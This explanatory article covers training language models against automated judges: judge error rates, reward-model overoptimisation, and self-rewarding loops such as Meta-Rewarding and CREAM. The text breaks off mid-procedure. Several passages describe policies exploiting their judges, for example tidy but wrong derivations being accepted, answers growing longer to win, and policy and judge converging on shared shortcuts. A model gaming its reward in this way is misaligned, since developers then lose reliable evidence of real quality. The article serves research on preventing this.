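# Training a model against a judge that changes with it: bias amplification, collapse and stable equilibria

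## How a model is trained against a judge

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After this stage, a model can produce both good and bad answers, with no particular tendency towards the good ones. Developers therefore train it further on verdicts about its own answers. Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, and a training run needs a great many, so an automated judge usually provides most of them.

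The policy is the model learning to produce answers. The judge is whatever scores those answers during training. It can be a set of automatic tests, a language model with written grading instructions, or the policy itself in a second role. Very often it is a reward model, a network trained on human preferences or other labels to output a numerical score.

### One prompt, one round

In each round of training, the policy generates answers, the judge scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers inside the network) to make high-scoring answers more probable.

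Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the policy samples four answers. Two correctly give 408, one gives 418 after a long, tidy derivation, and one gives 398. The judge scores each answer 1 or 0 without an answer key. It gives both correct answers a 1, gives 418 a 1 because of the tidy derivation, and gives 398 a 0. The update then makes both 408 and 418 more probable. It can't distinguish correct answers from the incorrect one that scored 1, because the policy receives only the score from the judge.

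In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, how strongly each answer affects the policy depends on how its score compares with the others in its group. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from the answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Here the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +0.58 and the rejected one −1.73. If the judge had given all four the same score, every advantage would be zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO doesn't need this network, but it needs more samples; *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question.

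### The KL penalty and preference pairs

Left to itself, an update of this kind will keep moving the policy towards whatever scores well. Most methods hold it back with a penalty on its distance from a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's probability for it. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The training objective becomes

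average score − β × KL(policy, reference),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having it. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones.

The best possible policy under this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model and r(y) is its score. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer gets 73% of their combined probability at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. A weak penalty (small β) thus turns a small difference in score, which may be the judge's error, into a near-certain preference for one answer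 over the other.

Algorithms apply the penalty in different places, and some omit it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), a variant of GRPO, drops the penalty for simplicity and to save memory.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the other kind of update that matters here, works from pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. To see where it comes from, start with the usual way of fitting a reward model to such pairs. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so that only the difference in scores counts. Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. Rafailov and his co-authors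 then turned the formula for the best policy around. If a policy π is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

−log s(β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l))),

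where w is the preferred answer, l the other, and s the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Minimising it raises the probability of w relative to l, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy's implied reward currently ranks the wrong way round. That weighting matters: without it, Rafailov and colleagues found, the model can degenerate.

DPO needs no separate reward model during the update, but a person or a judge still has to choose the better answer in each pair. In the original method, people did this once, on a fixed set of answers. When a judge labels new pairs from the current policy in every round, DPO is as exposed to the judge's errors as GRPO is. In the multiplication example, DPO would train on "418 beats 398" like any other pair.

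### Measuring the judge's errors

Suppose someone checks 100 of the policy's answers against the truth and compares the result with the judge's verdicts. The numbers are invented.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The judge accepts 54 of 60 correct answers, a true-positive rate of 0.9, and 12 of 40 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 0.3. Its discrimination, J, also called Youden's index, is the first rate minus the second, which is 0.6 here. At J = 1 the judge makes no mistakes. At J = 0 it accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdict gives no information about correctness. Below zero, it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

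Plain accuracy would hide this, because a judge that accepted everything would be right on 60 of these 100 answers and have a J of zero. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case on 1,000 labelled examples in which one judge had higher accuracy than another (0.90 against 0.85) but a lower J (0.49 against 0.61). The paper also shows how J affects measured improvement. If x is the true share of correct answers, the judge accepts a share equal to its false-positive rate plus J times x, which here is 0.3 + 0.6x. If the judge's error rates stay the same, a policy that improves from 60 to 80 correct answers in 100 will seem to improve from 66 to 78.

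The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. In this table, it is 6 percentage points. The gap is useful but can hide errors, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Here the judge wrongly accepted 12 answers and wrongly rejected 6.

For GRPO, J also determines the direction of learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for a judge that returns 0 or 1. The average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the table the standard deviation is about 0.47, so the difference is about 1.27 in favour of correct answers. If p is the share of wrong answers to a prompt, their simplified model makes it change at the rate

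−η × (J/standard deviation) × p²(1 − p)²,

with η the learning rate. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. Noise slows this down without changing where it ends. When J is negative, wrong answers take over, and at exactly zero there is no systematic movement at all. The model also assumes that the policy already gets the prompt right now and then; if p starts at 1 it stays there. Training a model of 3 billion parameters on Python tasks, with artificial errors in the scores, reproduced the change of direction at J = 0.

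Ordinary imperfect checkers don't seem to amplify the errors they miss. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of weak test suites for code, found no growth in the wrong answers that passed the tests in any of the three families it examined. Their share drifted down in one family and stayed flat in the other two.

All this holds when the error rates are fixed, but Rad and colleagues note that the rates may drift as the policy and judge change together. They can drift even when the judge doesn't change, because an error rate depends on both the judge and the answers it grades. Suppose that training teaches the policy to write its 40 wrong answers in the style of the tidy derivation, and the same judge now accepts 36 of them. Its false-positive rate is 0.9 and J is zero. It accepts 90 answers in 100 instead of 66, although the number of correct answers is still 60.

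### Overoptimisation of a fixed judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of how true quality changes when a policy is trained hard against a fixed judge. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the standard for true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as judges. They then trained the policy against one of these judges, using the gold model only to measure the quality of the policy's answers.

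The judge's score went on rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, reached a peak and then fell, which is the pattern researchers call overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the judge. Under best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone and simply picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the curve was d(a − bd). Setting the slope to zero puts the first peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) and the second at d = a/(2b). Beyond the peak the losses mount: on the fitted curves, best-of-n has lost its whole gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times. Larger judges had a smaller b and so a later, higher peak. Judges with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from were hardly better than chance.

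Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a judge's score can overstate quality. The first is that high scores partly reflect errors in the answer's favour, so selecting on the score selects for those errors as well as for quality. If the noise is well behaved, this makes the gains smaller than they look but does not reverse them. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to the second reason, which is that the policy starts producing answers unlike those the judge was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, for example, it will keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. A fixed judge therefore becomes less reliable as the policy changes.

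In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far along the curve of true quality against distance from the starting model, but did not improve the curve. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the set-up with open models and made a quarter of the preference labels wrong to mimic disagreement between human raters. With a single judge, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and this penalty clearly reduced quality. With five judges, combined by taking the lowest score or by penalising disagreement among them, they needed only 0.01.

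Leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods follow the same curve when win rates judged by GPT-4 are used in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) ties how far a model can safely be optimized to the judge's training data. In its theory, and in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By this rule, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 11%.

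In all of these experiments, the "truth" is another model or, in the DPO work, GPT-4's preferences. The curves show how a policy diverges from the source of the judge's labels, or from a substitute for that source. They don't measure how much the source differs from what people want.

### Four arrangements of policy and judge

If a fixed judge goes stale, an obvious response is to let it change along with the policy. Training then becomes a closed loop, in which the policy's outputs or weights also alter the judge. The table compares the fixed judge with three closed loops.

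| Arrangement | What can move | What data moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge | The policy only | The judge's scores on the policy's answers |
| Separate judge, retrained at intervals | The policy at every update, the judge at each retraining | Policy: the judge's scores. Judge: new labels on recent answers from the policy, often mixed with older data |
| Slow copy | The policy at every update, with the judge trailing behind | Policy: the judge's scores. Judge: no data of its own, only the policy's past weights |
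| One model in both roles | One set of weights, and so both roles at once | The model's verdicts on its own answers, plus any outside labels that developers add |

*DeepSeekMath* contains an early example of a separate judge retrained at intervals. After each stage of GRPO, the developers built a new training set for the judge, a reward model, from the policy's latest answers, mixed in 10% of the older data, and continued training it on the result. They also reset the reference model to the current policy, so the KL penalty limited how far the policy could move within each stage but not in total.

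A slow copy is a judge whose weights are a moving average of the policy's. After each update, its new weights are m times its old weights plus (1 − m) times the policy's, with m slightly below one. At m = 0.99, about half of the average comes from the last 69 updates. The judge is never trained directly on labels, and changes in the policy reach it only gradually.

When the same model produces and grades the answers, as in self-rewarding models, there is no such delay. An update meant to improve the answers can also change the grading in the same step, even if no one intended it.

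The arrangements also differ in how much outside evidence they use, meaning labels, tests or scores that come from neither the policy nor the judge. A retrained judge may get its new labels from people, from an answer key (as in *DeepSeekMath*, where the label depended on whether the final answer was correct) or from another language model with its own blind spots. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that without outside evidence, the policy and the judge can adapt to each other until they settle on shared shortcuts.

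The judge's score cannot show that this has happened. In the example of the 100 answers, acceptance rose from 66 to 90 with no more correct answers than before, and in a closed loop the judge's standard may have changed too. Determining whether training in any such loop is improving the answers or only raising their scores therefore requires evidence from outside the loop.

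## When the same model is policy and judge

If the same model both writes and grades the answers, training that improves the policy might also improve the judge, so each round would start with better judgments than the last. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta.

### Self-rewarding, step by step

Human preferences enter the training data only at the start. The researchers drew two seed sets from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The first set has 3,200 prompts with top-ranked human answers and teaches the model to follow instructions. The second set teaches it to grade answers. To build the second set, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the first and had it write an evaluation and a score for each answer to prompts that had several ranked answers. They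 kept the evaluations whose scores matched the human ranking and discarded some of those with the most common score, which left 1,630 examples. Fine-tuning the base model on both sets produced the first model, M1.

The grading prompt tells the judge to give up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and to write a short justification before the total. With this prompt, a model that had seen no grading examples ranked 65.1% of answer pairs in the same order as people did. It did so for only 26.6% of pairs with another five-point prompt, which listed the grades as quality levels.

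A round then has five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer three times, and the average is the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the prompt drops out.
5. DPO trains the next model on these pairs.

M1 produced 3,964 pairs for training M2, and M2 produced 6,942 for training M3. The paper counts three iterations, but only M2 and M3 were trained on the model's own judgments, because M1 came from ordinary supervised training.

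| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rate, which doubled in two rounds, comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge improved too, although the model saw no new grading examples after M1. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is itself an instruction-following task, so a model that follows instructions better will also grade better. But the judge's improvement was small. The human-checked grading examples had raised agreement by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added 3 more. The agreement test also used human-written answers, whereas in training the judge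 grades the model's own.

Automated judges tend to favour long answers, so the growth in length makes the win rate hard to interpret, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. When the authors blindly compared answers to 50 prompts, later models also had a larger advantage over the supervised baseline. But the models did not improve on tests with answer keys. From M1 to M3, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The researchers note that their seed prompts contain little material of this kind, and conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

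The researchers also used a model from outside the loop, another company's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps they saved a copy of the model being trained and had Claude 2 compare its answers with those of the previous copy. They expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings, but left open how many rounds that would take and whether the policy could learn to exploit its own grading.

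### Training the judge as well

After M1, nothing in this procedure trains the judge directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) proposes that this is why improvement from self-rewarding levels off, and adds a third role for the same model. As meta-judge, the model compares two of its own evaluations of an answer and picks the more accurate one.

The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the grading examples from the earlier work. In each round the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and evaluated every answer eleven times. The researchers used the average scores to choose pairs of answers for training the policy. To train the judge, they took the answer to each prompt whose eleven scores varied most, because the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge then compared the evaluations of that answer two at a time, in both orders.

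A meta-judge may favour whichever evaluation comes first, so the researchers gave less weight to wins from the favoured position. For example, if evaluations in first position won 60% of the decided comparisons, a win from first position would have a weight of 0.4 and a win from second position 0.6. They then used the weighted wins to compute each evaluation's Elo rating, a score used to rank chess players. They paired the highest- and lowest-rated evaluations and used DPO to train the model on these preference pairs alongside the answer pairs.

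The method also changes how it selects answers for the pairs, to keep answers from growing longer. The chosen answer is the shortest one with a score between (1 − ρ)S₁ + ρS₀ and S₁, where S₁ and S₀ are the highest and lowest scores for that prompt. The rejected answer is the longest one in the corresponding band at the bottom. With scores from 1 to 5 and ρ = 0.25, the chosen answer is the shortest with a score of at least 4, and the rejected answer is the longest with a score of at most 2. At ρ = 0 the rule has no effect, and the method always chooses the top-scoring answer. The meta-judge also favored long evaluations, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning evaluation exceeded a set length.

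The next table gives AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects statistically for differences in answer length. The comparison model used ordinary self-rewarding with the same rule for choosing answers.

| Round | Self-rewarding with length control | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 25.47% | 25.47% |
| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% |
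| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% |

Answers averaged 1,943 characters before the first round and about 2,000 after the fourth under both methods, so a simple rule for choosing pairs was enough to prevent the growth in length that Yuan and colleagues had seen. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, meta-rewarding raised the original Llama model's score from 20.6% to 29.1%.

The evidence that the meta-judge caused the difference is weaker. After three rounds the two methods were only 0.6 points apart. Most of the advantage appeared in the fourth round, although the judge was trained only in the first two rounds and the last two used answer pairs alone. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. The meta-judge also uses the same weights as the judge it corrects. It can catch an evaluation that misapplies the grading instructions, but if the model has learned something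 false, the error is likely to affect all three roles.

### Confident labels for near-ties

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) attribute the fading gains to overconfident labels. When two answers are about equally good, the judge still has to pick one, and DPO treats the choice as certain. The error then becomes part of the model that labels the next round.

Their experiments use Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which they consider too small to grade reliably from a prompt, so the judge is DPO's implicit reward. Let x be the reward of the answer the model ranks higher minus the reward of the other. The DPO loss is −log s(x), with s the logistic function as before. Its slope, −(1 − s(x)), is always negative, so an update on this pair always makes x larger. If the model ranked the pair the wrong way round, the label repeats the mistake and training makes the model more certain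 of it. The paper proves that the loss converges under this procedure, but a low loss only means that the model agrees with its own labels.

CREAM softens the labels according to how far two successive models agree. The current model and its predecessor each rank the same five answers to a prompt, which gives ten pairs to compare. If they order eight of these pairs the same way, their agreement is C = 0.8. (The paper computes this from Kendall's τ, a standard measure of rank agreement, as C = (τ + 1)/2.) Averaging over all prompts gives one value of C for the round, and the loss for each pair becomes

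−C log s(x) − (1 − C) log s(−x).

The added term is the DPO loss with the two answers swapped. The slope is now s(x) − C, which is zero when s(x) = C. At C = 0.8, training stops widening the gap once x reaches log 4, about 1.39. At C = 0.5, the stopping point is x = 0, where the model prefers neither answer. C = 1 gives ordinary DPO, which has no finite stopping point. But because C is an average, the method softens clear-cut labels as much as doubtful ones.

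The researchers ran both methods for several rounds on Llama-3 and tested the models on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. The benchmarks have answer keys, so the averages below measure correctness without relying on another model's preferences.

| Average accuracy (%) | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
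| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

Ordinary self-rewarding gained less than a point and then collapsed, with accuracy on GSM8K falling from 78.4% to 59.3%. CREAM peaked at M4 and lost about one point afterwards. A run that stopped at M3, as the original self-rewarding experiment did, would have shown hardly any of this decline.

Llama-2, the weaker model, deteriorated sooner. Its average fell from 49.35% at M1 to 40.08% at M3 with self-rewarding, while CREAM reached 50.51%. Training with an external reward model, which also had access to the benchmarks' training labels, raised the average to 59.35%. CREAM's regularisation therefore prevented the decline in Llama-2 but produced only about a tenth of the improvement achieved with the external reward model. On Llama-3, CREAM did better than training with the external reward model, which reached 82.12% at M3.

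Agreement between rounds is an imperfect sign of reliability, because each model has learned from its predecessor's labels and may have inherited its mistakes. In CREAM's second preference round, average agreement was 0.92, but its rankings were at most 70% accurate on labelled pairs. The first preference round has no earlier reward to compare with, so the method uses the initial model's plain probabilities instead. Average agreement in that round was only 0.39, and a value below 0.5, taken literally, pushes the model slightly towards the answer it ranked lower.

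### Two reward signals in one model

Developers can get a self-rewarding model's ranking of two responses either by prompting it for a grade or by computing the implicit reward from its probabilities. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods during self-rewarding training of the open model Mistral-7B. On newly generated pairs, the two rankings disagreed 49.5% of the time after the first round and 52.5% after the third, close to the 50% expected by chance.

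The prompted judge was the weaker of the two. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, Mistral-7B judged about 50% of pairs correctly, which is no better than chance, and Mistral's instruction-tuned version judged about 60% correctly. Yuan and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter judge that agreed with people on 78.7% of pairs. The tests differ, but the gap in accuracy may explain why self-rewarding helped their model and did little for Mistral-7B.

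Zhou and colleagues also reported both kinds of win rate for the instruction-tuned model, which shows how length can create the appearance of progress.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 16.14% | 26.09% | 27.20% | 28.44% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

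After the first round, the raw win rate kept rising while the length-controlled win rate fell. Yuan and colleagues reported only raw win rates for their 70-billion-parameter model, whose answers lengthened even faster, so part of its improvement may also come from longer answers.

Zhou and colleagues bring the signals together with a loss that penalises the KL divergence between their preference probabilities. Each signal serves in turn as a fixed target for the other, but only where it is at least 70% confident. A further term rewards confident predictions so that the probabilities don't match by both settling at 50%. DPO then trains only on pairs where both signals favour the same answer. The method also averages verdicts from four versions of the judging prompt and subtracts a length penalty.

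After three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate had risen from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%, and a strong external reward model raised it to 15.9%. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round, leaving out a different component each time, the result dropped by 1.1 to 2.5 points, so no single component accounts for the improvement. On RewardBench, pairs on which the two signals agreed were also more likely to be labelled correctly. Agreement is therefore a useful filter, though two signals from the same weights can still agree on the wrong label.

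### Chosen and rejected answers that converge

Even with a perfectly accurate judge, the contrast that DPO learns from would shrink as training goes on, because the policy's worst answers improve along with its best ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using GPT-4o-mini, an outside model, to score the chosen and rejected answers in every round of self-rewarding. Over four rounds, the difference between the two scores shrank by a factor of nine. The model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, taken from its last layer, also became more alike.

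The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this matters. For a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, it is

−β × (1 − s(r)) × (g(w) − g(l)),

where r is the difference in implicit reward and g(y) is the gradient of log π(y), the direction in which a change to the weights most increases the probability of answer y. The factor 1 − s(r) lies between 0 and 1. At the start of a round the policy and the reference model are identical, so r = 0 and the factor is exactly one half. It cannot compensate for a small difference between g(w) and g(l).

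If the two answers were identical, g(w) and g(l) would cancel, because the update would be trying to raise and lower the same probability. Now suppose that they are merely similar, with internal representations h(w) and h(l). If g changes smoothly as the representation changes, there is a constant K for which

|g(w) − g(l)| ≤ K × |h(w) − h(l)|.

If K stays bounded, the right-hand side goes to zero as the representations converge, and so does the gradient. The right-hand side is only an upper bound, so the gradient need not shrink ninefold when the scores do. Even when the gradient is small, a model trained with Adam, a very common optimiser, may keep moving at much the same speed with less and less guidance, because Adam rescales gradients by their recent size.

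As answers converge, the overconfident labels that CREAM describes also become more likely. Suppose one answer is truly 2 points better than another, and each of the judge's scores has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge will order the pair correctly 92% of the time. If the true difference shrinks to a ninth of its size, the judge will be right only 56% of the time.

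Where CREAM softens the labels on weak pairs, temporal self-rewarding tries to make the pairs more distinct. It does so in two phases per round:

1. The current model and the original supervised model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all of them. The chosen answer is the current model's best. The rejected answer is the worst from either model, which will often come from the original one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
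2. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current model scores them. If the best of these beats the chosen answer from phase 1, it takes its place. The rejected answer stays the same. DPO then trains the current model on the revised pairs, which gives the model for the next round.

Each round of this method involves two DPO runs, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. On Llama-3.1-8B it reached a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.69% for self-rewarding (27.94% and 19.92% when controlled for length). Using only the old model's rejected answers, without a future model, gave 29.06% after four rounds, so most of the benefit came from taking the rejected answers from the old model. On Llama-3.1-70B the advantage nearly disappeared, with 33.66% against 32.91%.

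Anchoring has a possible drawback. If the current model differs from the original in a systematic but irrelevant way, such as writing longer answers, that difference will match the labels in many pairs, and the model can learn it through DPO along with quality. The final model's answers averaged 2,063 characters, compared with 1,324 for the original.

In these experiments, ordinary self-rewarding was still improving on AlpacaEval after four rounds, and its GSM8K accuracy rose slightly, from 53.0% to 55.0%. This shows that the collapse in quality in the CREAM experiments is not inevitable. The judge graded from a prompt here and used the implicit reward in CREAM, but the set-ups also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate a cause. Replacing the model's own grading with Auto-J 13B, a separate model built for evaluation, improved ordinary self-rewarding and also temporal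 self-rewarding, which already had better pairs.

### Anchoring the judge in checkable cases

The methods described so far mostly reuse signals already in the model. Some larger systems from 2025 and 2026 also regularly train the judge on cases where its verdict can be independently checked.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, acts as its own critic on open-ended requests such as creative writing, comparing its answers in pairs against written criteria. It also trains on problems whose solutions a program can check, and the developers keep updating the critic with the policy's latest attempts at these problems. This keeps the critic current with the policy and provides labels that don't depend on the critic's own judgments. For open-ended requests, however, the method relies on these improvements transferring, and a critic that gets better at recognising faulty code may not get better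 at judging essays.

Mathematical proofs lie between these cases. An answer key can confirm a final number, but it can't show whether the argument is sound. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, therefore trains a verifier to find faults in a proof and grade it, using grades from human experts. A verifier could match the expert's grade while inventing faults, so a meta-verifier checks whether the faults are real and whether they justify the grade. The generator, which writes the proofs, learns from the verifier's scores and is also rewarded for assessing its own work accurately. The extra layer resembles the one in meta-rewarding, but here experts also graded examples of the verifier's criticism, so the meta-verifier doesn't depend only on the model's own judgments.

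In other systems, the grading criteria also change during training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes EvoRubrics, which optimises the policy together with a second component that writes the criteria, and Rubric-ARM, which alternates between training the criteria writer and training the judge that applies the criteria. These designs can adapt the criteria to new kinds of answers, but they add another component that can drift. The medical model Baichuan-M2 pairs its criteria generator with a simulated patient and evaluates whole consultations. According to the survey, its reward still has a human basis because medical records, real conversations and professional standards determine what the evaluator learns to reward.

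## What retraining a separate reward model fixes and what it can worsen

A fixed judge becomes less accurate as the policy's answers move away from the ones the judge was trained on. This is called staleness, and the usual remedy is to retrain the judge on recent answers.

### How much accuracy a fixed judge can lose

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated judges, reports that a judge grading answers without a reference solution correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If it accepted correct answers at the same rate for both models, its discrimination fell by 0.51. The same drop would take the judge in the earlier example of 100 answers from 0.6 to 0.09. The judge probably missed more errors because stronger models make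 fewer obvious mistakes.

The same judge wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. An improving policy has the most left to learn on hard problems, so these errors also matter more as training goes on.

These figures compare answers from different models, not from one policy as it trains. The survey does cite a reinforcement learning case in which a fixed judge of individual reasoning steps lost accuracy as the policy trained. Gupta and Joshi regard staleness as a hypothesis for judges that compare an answer with an answer key.

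### Repeating the cycle with new preferences

In each round of iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect preferences on the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model on them and optimise the policy against it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether this process reduces overoptimisation or only postpones it.

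Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the judges had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a new judge from the same starting checkpoint and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

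The rounds can share information in several ways, and the researchers compared these options:

| What carries over | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only; all rounds together; a sample from all rounds that keeps the total constant |
| Reward models | Newest only; the mean or the minimum of all models' scores; one model with averaged weights |
| Policy's starting point | The last policy; a point between that policy's initial and final weights; the original supervised model |

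The best combination kept all the preference data and restarted the policy from the supervised model in every round. With this combination, the gap between the judge's score and the gold score narrowed each round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at the same KL divergence. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at such distances, however the researchers combined the data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

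Keeping all the data gives the fourth judge four times as many comparisons as the first, so part of its advantage may come from quantity. But a judge trained only on the newest 1,000 prompts also prevented the fall below zero, with no more data than the first judge had. Its data came from a later policy, so fresh answers help even when the amount of data stays the same. Keeping the old answers helps further, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The constant-size sample did only slightly better than the newest data alone.

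Combining old and new judges was less useful than pooling all the data. With 70-million-parameter judges, averaging their scores or weights did not clearly improve on using the newest judge alone. With 160-million-parameter judges, taking the mean or minimum of their scores worked nearly as well as pooling.

An average can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers, which matter most because the policy moves towards them. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of judge and gold scores, after putting both on a common scale. In every round, the distributions came closer while the policy approached the answers in the judge's training data, then diverged as the policy moved beyond them. They diverged more slowly with later judges than with the first.

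### Why restarting the policy helped

Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. In one configuration, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are. If all the answers to a prompt are nearly alike, even a better judge will find few differences to reward.

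The intermediate option starts the next round from weights

(1 − η) × (weights at the start of the last round) + η × (weights at its end),

where η lies between 0 and 1. This produced steady improvement on average, and more with the larger judge, but it did not rescue the runs that had overoptimised badly.

Restarting the policy removes the exploits from its weights, while the stored preference data keeps examples of them for training the next judge. However, the policy must relearn its real improvements in every round, which limits how much it can improve. *DeepSeekMath* instead continued from the current policy and used labels from an answer key, a combination that Wolf and colleagues did not test.

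### Updating the judge at every step

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) update the judge alongside the policy instead of between long rounds. Their 1.5-billion-parameter judge scores a mathematical answer given the question and a reference answer. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on 58,700 examples that a language model and a rule-based checker, Math-Verify, had labelled the same way.

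During training, the new labels come from the answer key by way of Math-Verify:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a problem, the judge scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. Math-Verify compares the answers with the key. The method picks one of the accepted answers at random as the positive example.
3. An assistant model rewrites this answer so that it ends in a wrong result, and Math-Verify checks that the result no longer matches the key.
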